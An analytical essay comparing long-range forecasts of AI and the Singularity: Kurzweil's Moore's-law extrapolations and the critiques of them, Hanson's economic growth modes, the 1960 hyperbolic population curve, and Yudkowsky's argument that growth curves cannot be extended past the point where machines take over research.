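Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects machines to expand human brainpower a billionfold. He expects machines to match human brainpower in the early 2030s, but does not consider that a profound expansion. AI Impacts finds the later date puzzling. If the machines produced each year in the early 2030s match the brainpower of all humanity, it is hard to see why the disruption should take another decade, so 2045 makes more sense as a latest date than as a best guess. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the machines produced in a year when he should count those in use, though the two numbers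 are probably close if machines last only a few years.

A more serious problem with the arithmetic is that its top row requires faster growth than the fastest past rate Kurzweil has reported, one doubling a year. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which assumes specialised chips and spare capacity borrowed over the internet. Starting from that figure still takes twenty doublings, or one every eight months. At the rate since 2005, one doubling every 16 months, the step would take 27 years from the higher figure and 40 from the lower, which would delay the Singularity to around 2060 or 2070.

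Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world was still on schedule for 2045. He has also lowered the target, and now describes people adding millions of times the computing power of their brains, rather than the billion times he wrote of in 2005. At 16 months per doubling, a target a thousand times lower takes about thirteen fewer years to reach.

Kurzweil expects machines to take over the research. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Yet he predicts the date of the Singularity from a curve that human engineers produced. Yudkowsky has raised this difficulty with him in conversation.

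### Tuomi's attack on the data

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi (2002) argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that there was no point in asking when Moore's law would end, because "It never was valid." Using Intel's own figures, he found that the number of transistors on its microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, though very irregularly. The doubling time was about 33 months after the 80386 processor, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

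Tuomi also tested the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, against Intel's microprocessors. The first had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a chip with about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4. Doubling every two years misses by only about 10 million, but even this match is partly due to a change in what the chips contained. Intel had begun putting memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same chip as the processor.

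He also makes a subtler objection to how chips are dated. A chip stays in production for about a decade, so whoever draws the chart has to choose a year for it. The 16-kilobit memory chip became available in 1976, but based on the quantities shipped, it could be placed in 1983. A seven-year range makes it easy to choose dates that bring the points closer to a straight line.

Kurzweil published a reply, and Tuomi answered it. Kurzweil's 2001 essay already contained a good defence. In it, he rejected transistor counts as the measure and preferred computing speed per dollar, which also reflects better circuit design and other improvements that leave the number of transistors unchanged. Tuomi also disputed the popular claims about computing power and cost, but growth can be huge even if its rate varies, and computing power clearly grew enormously between 1971 and 2000.

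Tuomi's figures weaken predictions of specific dates more than the general claim of rapid growth. Computing power takes about two and a half times as long to reach any given level if it doubles every 54 months rather than every 22, and both rates come from the same company's products within three decades.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's law covers more than computers. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that major steps have come closer together since life began. The first cells took billions of years and the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the first technologies, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a major shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In the 2005 book he plots such events on logarithmic axes, with the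 time before the present on one and the time to the next event on the other, and they fall close to a straight line.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted that a trend of this kind predicts anything. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he raised the possibility that it comes from playing "connect-the-dots" with an arbitrary selection of milestones. The spacing between milestones depends on which ones are chosen.

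Any such list also overrepresents recent events, because people remember them better and divide them more finely. Suppose someone lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps between events are 900,000 years, then 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90. These gaps form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes only because the person chose one event for each power of ten. A scholar who chose events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with history appearing to speed up towards 1500.

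Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose events to suit his argument by combining fifteen lists, most of which other people had drawn up for other purposes, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists show the same pattern. This answers the charge, but it does not show that the crowding of events near the present is real, because the compilers all lived in recent times and would share a bias toward recent events. The pace of change has surely risen since the Stone Age, but the chart cannot measure by how much, and it adds little to the case for any particular date.

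Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, made a related argument in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve has no special point, so an explosion seems to lie just ahead from anywhere on it. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he never meant a point of infinite growth. He had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer finds it difficult to see. This answers Kelly's mathematical objection, but it means Kurzweil chose 2045 as the threshold, since the curve does not single out that year.

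### An industry's history or a destiny

Critics also object to the word "law". In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that Kurzweil traces the same growth of order back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the Singularity our "destiny". They contrast this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and the technology proves possible. This is a more modest claim, and a forecast doesn't need a stronger one.

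Kurzweil had a predecessor in the American historian Henry Adams, who proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 based on how quickly coal output doubled. Adams later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

The history of the chip industry gives reasons to doubt that its growth was inevitable. Tuomi retells Moore's account of a crisis between 1965 and 1968, when manufacturers failed to produce chips as complex as the trend allowed. Packages had too few external connections, and complex chips were often so specialised that customers wanted only 10 to 100 of each, which sharply raised design costs. The industry grew by making two new products, the electronic calculator and the memory chip, which were simple enough to design and wanted in huge numbers, rather than by solving these problems.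 Soon afterwards, the microprocessor let chip makers pass much of the design work to programmers. Tuomi concludes that the growth reflected unusual economic conditions, in which supply ran ahead of demand for decades, and that forecasters cannot assume these conditions will last.

Kurzweil would not deny the accidents. He writes that every point on his curves represents an intense human drama of invention and competition, and he finds it remarkable that this chaos produces such smooth trends. He can argue that if calculators had not rescued the industry, something else would have. The five types of hardware give that argument some support, but they provide only four transitions from one type to the next, a small number from which to infer a law.

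### How the forecasts have turned out

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, so people can check them. Kurzweil graded his own predictions, counting 102 of 108 correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 (86 per cent) in another.

Independent graders were much less generous. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

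These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance for claims this specific, but admitted that this was only an impression. The scores also depend on how one counts the predictions. For example, the book predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads will still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got a point for predicting little change in local roads.

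The forecasts for 2019 did considerably worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), the assessors found more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. Their instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, were to ignore the effects of the pandemic and to judge only whether a statement was accurate, however trivial, which should have helped Kurzweil.

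Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions concern how soon people would adopt a technology or what form it would take. He predicted in *Accelerating Intelligence* that "By 2009, computers will disappear", with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina. He did better with software. In a discussion of Armstrong's results, one reader observed that forecasts about speech recognition and translation came true only shortly before 2019, and that nobody would have reached them in 1999 by extrapolating from the methods of the time. In the 1980s Kurzweil also expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His predictions about what computers would be able to do have therefore been more accurate than those about how people would use them, which counts in favour of the 2029 forecast.

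### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

That forecast now looks good. Kurzweil has kept to it for more than two decades, and for much of that time many critics thought it far too optimistic. AI systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Turing test requires a machine to pass for human in written conversation, which is no longer an obvious obstacle. Kurzweil has also made a stronger version of the forecast, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do." This would include all manual work, which no machine can do yet.

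If the date proves right, Kurzweil's reasoning will still have been only partly right. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, and he used the growth of brain scanning to estimate when it would be ready. Developers instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text. The 2001 essay does mention training massively parallel neural networks and having computers read all of the world's literature, but as a less compelling option than copying the brain.

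The hardware argument has held up better, since the methods that worked needed a great deal of cheap computation. Kurzweil's forecast still matches what happened only loosely, because he estimated when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, and the companies that built today's leading systems spent vastly more than that.

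## Hanson's case from the long history of growth

Kurzweil forecasts from the history of computing, while the economist Robin Hanson uses the history of the whole economy. Unlike Kurzweil, Hanson sees long periods of steady growth separated by a few abrupt jumps. He thinks another jump may come this century. He calls his method the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases rather than from its own details and causes (the inside view).

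### Three modes of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so most of the series is based on population. Output rose roughly in step with population because people lived close to subsistence until recently. Hanson took the series from the economic historian Brad DeLong and replaced its oldest figures with newer genetic estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago.

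In Hanson's model, a growth mode is a way of life that makes the economy grow exponentially, at its own constant rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy. It grows much faster than the rest, but hardly affects the total until it has become a large share of it, and then the whole economy speeds up to the new rate. Hanson combines an old mode, x, and a new one, y, with a formula from economics:

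output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit gives 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it gives 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms, so the change took centuries.

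| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it produced | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (of brain size) | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 155 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 245 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

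The top row shows how fast the largest animal brains grew before humans appeared, rather than economic growth. Hanson includes it as a comparison for hunting.

The bottom row also looks odd, since the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth century and the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson argues that the change to industry is so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it when he wrote, with output doubling about every 15 years.

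### How the next mode comes to double in weeks

Hanson assumes that the next jump will be similar in size to the earlier ones, so he divides the present mode's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each of the three speed-ups in the table. Industry was 145 times faster than farming. If the next mode is faster than industry by the same factor, its doubling time is 329 / 145, or about 2.3 weeks. The speed-up from brains to hunting gives 2.1 weeks, and the one from hunting to farming gives 1.3 weeks.

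An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows almost seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson calls this result fantastic, but argues that similar forecasts made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic. He suggests that computers that substitute for most human labour could cause such growth. He thinks growth near this speed would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

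To estimate when the next mode will arrive, Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has already lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming did, so by that measure the next mode should have come in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120. The new mode would arrive with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, it is invisible in 2040 and raises the growth rate by only 6 per cent of its previous value in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

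The close agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponentials, with an extra mode between farming and industry that doubled every 58 years. It has the same number of free parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but it gives doubling times for the next mode of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The longest of these is about a hundred times the first model's forecasts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an email announcing an early version of the work, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. Hanson writes in the abstract of another version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

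Hanson ran a hindcast using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he prefers and which yields the forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the full arrival of industry around 2060. But it got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, so Hanson concludes that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

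The model has fit growth less well since then. In 2020, when the farming and industrial terms are equal, the formula gives a growth rate that is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. The world economy has grown by only a little over 3 per cent a year this century. If industry's true doubling time is 15 years or more instead of 6.3, the same arithmetic still gives a next mode that doubles in weeks or months, but the three samples no longer agree.

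### The curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Hanson's main rival among long-run models is a single hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks continuously instead of in jumps. The best-known example is about population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and fitted them with

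population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. When the time left reaches zero the formula gives infinity, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Friday 13 November.

The three argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population might protect itself better and grow faster. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their population growth slows as their numbers rise. The three chose a hyperbola because that is the curve a population follows if its growth rate is proportional to its size. Their curve missed the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and they gave the date a margin of five and a half years. The table compares the curve with the population figures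 in DeLong (1998).

| Year | The 1960 curve (billions) | DeLong's figures (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1750 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

For decades after 1960 the forecast did well. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots the later data, estimates that population fell behind around 2000. The curve predicted 27 billion people for 2020, but there were fewer than 8 billion. When the doomsday date passed, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

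Growth rates showed the forecast failing before the totals did. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas on the curve it kept rising, to 2.7 per cent by 1990 and 5 per cent by 2007. Because the population had grown faster than the curve after the Second World War, the totals made the forecast look on track for about twenty years after its mechanism had stopped working.

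Population growth slowed because people became richer and chose to have fewer children, not because food ran out. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources, but a different model explains the slowdown better.

### Kremer's feedback between people and technology

The economist Michael Kremer supplied that model. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two assumptions. The first is that a population twice as large makes twice as many discoveries, and everyone benefits from all of them because inventions are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until people are back at subsistence, so technology determines how many people the land can feed.

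In the simplest version, let A be the level of technology and N the population. If each person adds the same amount to the growth rate of technology, then

growth rate of A = g × N

where g is a constant. If the number of people the land can feed is proportional to A, then N grows at the same rate as A, and

growth rate of N = g × N

This model adds a cause to the hyperbolic law of 1960. More people invent more, better technology feeds more people, and each round takes less time than the last. Kremer tested the idea on societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that began with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth, as the model implies.

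Kremer's model also shows why the population curve, which had held for two thousand years, failed within a few decades of publication. The growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size until about 1950. After that, technology kept improving, but people no longer turned the extra output into extra children, so one of the two links behind the curve broke. Economists call this danger the Lucas critique, and it is central to Yudkowsky's objection to Moore's law.

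The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies can turn output into more AI researchers by buying computers, they restore the broken link, with software in place of children. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, written a month before the doomsday date predicted in 1960, remark that hyperbolic growth is back as a hypothesis about software.

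### One bend or several

Hanson was the first to examine economic output, rather than population, over so long a span, according to a history of these models published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He also fitted a hyperbola to the same data, but the best fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, far worse than his growth modes. The modes had an advantage, however, because three exponentials and two transitions need eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola needs two or three. A formula with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better.

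The quality of the data is a deeper problem. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a one-off change in the growth rate fitted the evidence at least as well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the idea of separate agricultural and industrial revolutions also comes from this kind of guesswork. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks like continuous acceleration and fits a series of exponentials badly. Christiano accepted that the recent slowdown counts against continuous acceleration, but said it was unexpected under Hanson's model too.

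Hanson's arithmetic gives a similar result even if the data contain quite large errors. If farming societies really doubled every 1,800 years instead of every 909, the 2.3 weeks becomes a little over one week, which is still astonishing. But the arithmetic does depend on there being distinct growth modes, because without them there are no speed-ups to sample. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky treats as undisputed only that the period since the Industrial Revolution has been far shorter and had far faster growth than the ages before it. Either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain this. The record therefore supports the claim that growth has sped up enormously before, but gives much weaker support to any figure for the next doubling time.

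### Why Hanson distrusts detailed reasoning

Hanson defends the approach by pointing to how badly people forecast when they reason from details. In one experiment, psychologists asked a group to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and the group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before on average. Both finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days early finished one day early, which is also what they said they had done in the past.

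Hanson argued in a 2008 blog post, quoted at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), that in nearly everything written about a coming singularity, writers imagine the details of how it might happen and forget how quickly errors accumulate along a chain of reasoning. He thought they persist even after being warned because detailed reasoning shows off what they know, and that they excuse themselves by explaining why this case is exceptional.

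Hanson added a rule about concepts in his debate with Yudkowsky later that year, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He argued that inventing a new theory or abstraction is easy, but "far is just the wrong place to try new things," so people should test it on familiar cases first. Companies used to ask him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He told them yes, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions that come up often and resolve soon. Similarly, he argued, someone who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids between galaxies should first look for some nearby.

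Hanson compared AI with farming while accepting that the two differ. Any comparison ignores some details, and which details matter depends on the question. He argued that economists had already tested their concepts of innovation and growth on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky relied on concepts that were largely his own, such as "optimization". In economists' terms, the past jumps were changes in the growth rate of whole economies. Hanson therefore expected the next one to be shared widely too, and put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 per cent.

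Hanson's best example of a similar case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. This is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, except that people still did the research. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Engelbart's tools never replaced the people doing the research, so his case cannot show what happens when tools replace researchers.

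Yudkowsky tested the rule by asking which concepts, proven before humans existed, could have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The concession is significant because a rule that fails for the arrival of human intelligence could also fail for the arrival of machine intelligence. But the concession doesn't show that an untested concept would have done better, and Hanson has kept to the rule. In *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use unvetted abstractions.

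### Reference class tennis

The most damaging reply is that the outside view gives no single answer. A forecaster must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, pointed out that people choose very different ones. He called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". A commenter known as taw had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky offered a different class to show how easy it was to choose another.

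| Past cases | Chosen by | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Kurzweil | Progress continues along the same curve |
| Hunting, farming and industry | Hanson | The whole economy doubles every few weeks |
| Prophecies of a new world | taw | Nothing happens |
| The origin of life and of human design | Yudkowsky | A break so large that past trends are no guide |

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class all along.

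Yudkowsky accepts the results of the experiments on shopping and homework. A student's next essay resembles the last one about as closely as earlier essays resemble each other, and researchers have hundreds of cases to learn from. Self-improving AI differs from farming more than one essay differs from another, and Hanson has only three speed-ups to learn from. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that ignoring the details will improve a forecast about AI. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's answers were more precise than anyone's knowledge could justify, though he conceded that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument.

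Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 essay that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection, and had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. He agreed that the inside and outside views are the ends of a continuum. Outside views, he said, use features that are easy to observe and whose value many people recognise, while inside views use hidden features and longer chains of inference, so the question is how well grounded each concept is. Yudkowsky asked whether using features that are easier to observe was supposed to settle the matter.

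Observability can't settle which class in the table to use, because they all rest on observable features, such as output, transistor counts and failed prophecies. To prefer Hanson's class, a forecaster has to believe that AI will affect growth in the way farming and industry did, which is already a view about causes. Hanson's model also does poorly by his own rule. Farmer's group could check its formulas against thousands of past forecasts, whereas Hanson's hindcast covers one century, in which no new growth mode appeared. Yudkowsky's alternative has even less of a record, and he claimed only weak, qualitative predictions for it.

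## Why Yudkowsky sets the curves aside

Yudkowsky made only weak, qualitative predictions because he doubts that anyone can extend a growth curve past the point where machines take over the research. His argument applies to Hanson's growth modes as well as to Moore's law, but he aimed it mainly at Kurzweil. He starts by separating Kurzweil's claim from two others that go by the same name.

### Three schools of the Singularity

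Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the Singularity into three schools of thought, each with a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
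| Event horizon | Human brains produced all progress so far, and better minds will make the future far stranger | Only an equally smart mind could predict what a superhuman one will do, so the future after it arrives is unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

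The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts the computing power of 2099 by extending today's Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon school would say that nobody can know that figure, while the intelligence explosion school would say that the prediction is badly wrong, because minds running at the speed of transistors will have done the research.

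The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, since the first holds that we can't predict what superhuman minds will do, while the second predicts that they will speed up progress. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* suggests how to reconcile them. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves, which would have required them to play as well as it did. In the same way, someone might predict that superhuman researchers will make faster progress without knowing what they will invent.

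Forecasters can still use curves to date the arrival of superhuman AI, because until then people are still doing the research. Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity" in this sense, did this in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He based his forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, and calls what would follow nearly impossible to forecast.

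Yudkowsky's argument about what causes the curve casts doubt on Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity, but not on his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. The earlier forecast extends the curve only through years in which people do the research, while the later one extends it well beyond them.

People still confuse the schools. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* recalls that their 2008 conversation went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

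### A curve and what produces it

Yudkowsky set out his objection in November 2008, during his debate with Hanson. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never considered that his view of intelligence ought to produce numbers.

In his reply, Yudkowsky distinguishes a regularity from its causes. Moore's law describes the output of a process in which human engineers think, experiment and build. He calls a generalisation "surface" when someone extends the trend in the output across a change in the process without describing the process. Whether an extrapolation is surface therefore depends on how far it goes. He would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of people would be designing the chips. But extending it past the arrival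 of superintelligence assumes that it makes no difference who designs the chips.

That assumption leads to a strange result. If machines thought a million times as fast as people and computing speed still doubled every 18 months, the machines would do ten million years' worth of thinking in ten years, but their chips would become only about a hundred times faster. Human engineers would achieve the same improvement in those ten years.

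Yudkowsky notes that Moore's law could be exponential in calendar time, measured for example by Mars's orbits of the Sun, or in the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Because human brains run at a constant speed, past data fit both descriptions equally well. Only knowledge of how people make chips favours thinking time. Farmer's group faced the same problem when it tried to tell Moore's law from Wright's. Yudkowsky does not discuss the alternative that Wright's law offers, in which costs fall because factories make more units. In that case, researchers who think faster but build no more chips than before would gain much less.

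Yudkowsky calls his method the weak inside view, which means reasoning about the causes of a new process without knowing enough to calculate the result. He trusts such reasoning over an extrapolation only when the considerations overwhelmingly favor one side, and he thinks they do here. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers.

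Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson was not strongly attached to the series and put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. They disagreed more about what to use instead of the series than about how far to trust it.

### The exchange with Kurzweil

When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, he asked about a chart that showed Moore's law continuing unchanged as a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend observed among humans to a world of minds with a billion times as much computing power.

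Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep Moore's law going by developing the technologies it required. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes him as treating the curve as primary and the minds as secondary, taking whatever form kept the curve on track. Yudkowsky thinks the curve depends on the minds. Engineers produce the knowledge and tools that better chips require, and the curve reflects how fast they do it, so faster engineers should produce a steeper curve.

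Kurzweil also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as minds got better at improving them, a coincidence that would preserve the date. Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may since have changed his mind.

Yudkowsky supplies a better defence than Kurzweil gave. In this defence, Moore's law should take precedence as the better-observed trend, because it has held through many generations of chips and several types of hardware, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligence. The hindcasts of technology costs make this defence stronger than it was in 2001, but they share its weakness, since people did the research behind every curve in them.

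### The Lucas critique

Economists had already run into this weakness with the Phillips curve, which showed that, in past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Governments seemed able to get more jobs by accepting more inflation.

The data came from years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it relaxed that effort in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and acted accordingly. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that, to predict the effects of a new policy, forecasters should model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out the new pattern from there.

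In Yudkowsky's argument, Moore's law corresponds to the Phillips curve, and replacing human researchers with machines corresponds to the change of policy. The feature he expects to stay fixed is how much progress a researcher makes for a given amount of thinking. (Letting the researchers run on their own chips turns the exponential into a hyperbola, in a simple model he considers unrealistic.)

The Lucas critique supports only half of this conclusion. It gives a reason to expect the old curve to fail, but does not show whether growth will then be faster or slower. When the causes behind the 1960 world population forecast changed, for example, growth slowed. To conclude that chip progress will speed up, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that thinking is its main limit.

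### Minds a million times faster than neurons

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* defends that premise in a short dialogue. A sceptic objects that "knowledge" and "difficulty" are invented quantities that nobody measures, while anyone can count the transistors on a chip. Other invented quantities might give entirely different answers, so the sceptic prefers to extrapolate from the transistor counts.

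Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each neural operation also gives off roughly a million times as much heat as physics requires. It should therefore be possible to build a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human one, without any exotic computer. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in under 21 hours it would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. Yudkowsky asks whether 18 months is still the best estimate of how long this mind would take to develop its next generation of chips, when it would experience those months as one and a half million years.

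It is hard to say yes, but the example is weaker than its numbers make it look, because chips also have to be built. Yudkowsky concedes that fast minds might spend most of their time waiting for slower manual work and instruments. In high-energy physics and astronomy, researchers already queue for particle accelerators and telescopes, and thinking faster would mostly make them more frustrated. He replies that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thought limits most fields. He adds that once instruments became the limit, people would invest in faster ones, though these too take time to build.

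Chip making depends heavily on equipment. TSMC, for example, expects about a year between trial and volume production of its A14 process. If thinking took up half the time between two generations of chips, eliminating it would only double the pace, and if it took up 90 per cent, the pace would rise tenfold. Either speedup would break the old curve in the direction Yudkowsky expects, but both are far smaller than a millionfold.

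### How far he would trust a curve

Yudkowsky does not reject extrapolation in general. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Plato argues that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death. Phaecrinon objects that these are different processes. Plato accuses him of making the same excuse as every manager of a late software project, that this case is special.

Phaecrinon's answer divides problems by how much people know about them.

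- The outside view works for tasks such as writing a textbook, which many people have attempted under similar conditions.
- Detailed modelling works where engineers understand every part, as they did when they designed a spacecraft to land on the Moon before anyone had done it.
- Neither works well for a poorly understood process unlike any earlier one. Someone who knows a little about its internal workings may reach a tentative conclusion, and sometimes nobody can say anything useful.

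Yudkowsky puts AI takeoff in the last group. He gives the final word to Plato, who warns that two people who argue about internal causes may settle their dispute more easily, but might only be "coming to agreement on folly" when a crude comparison would have served them better.

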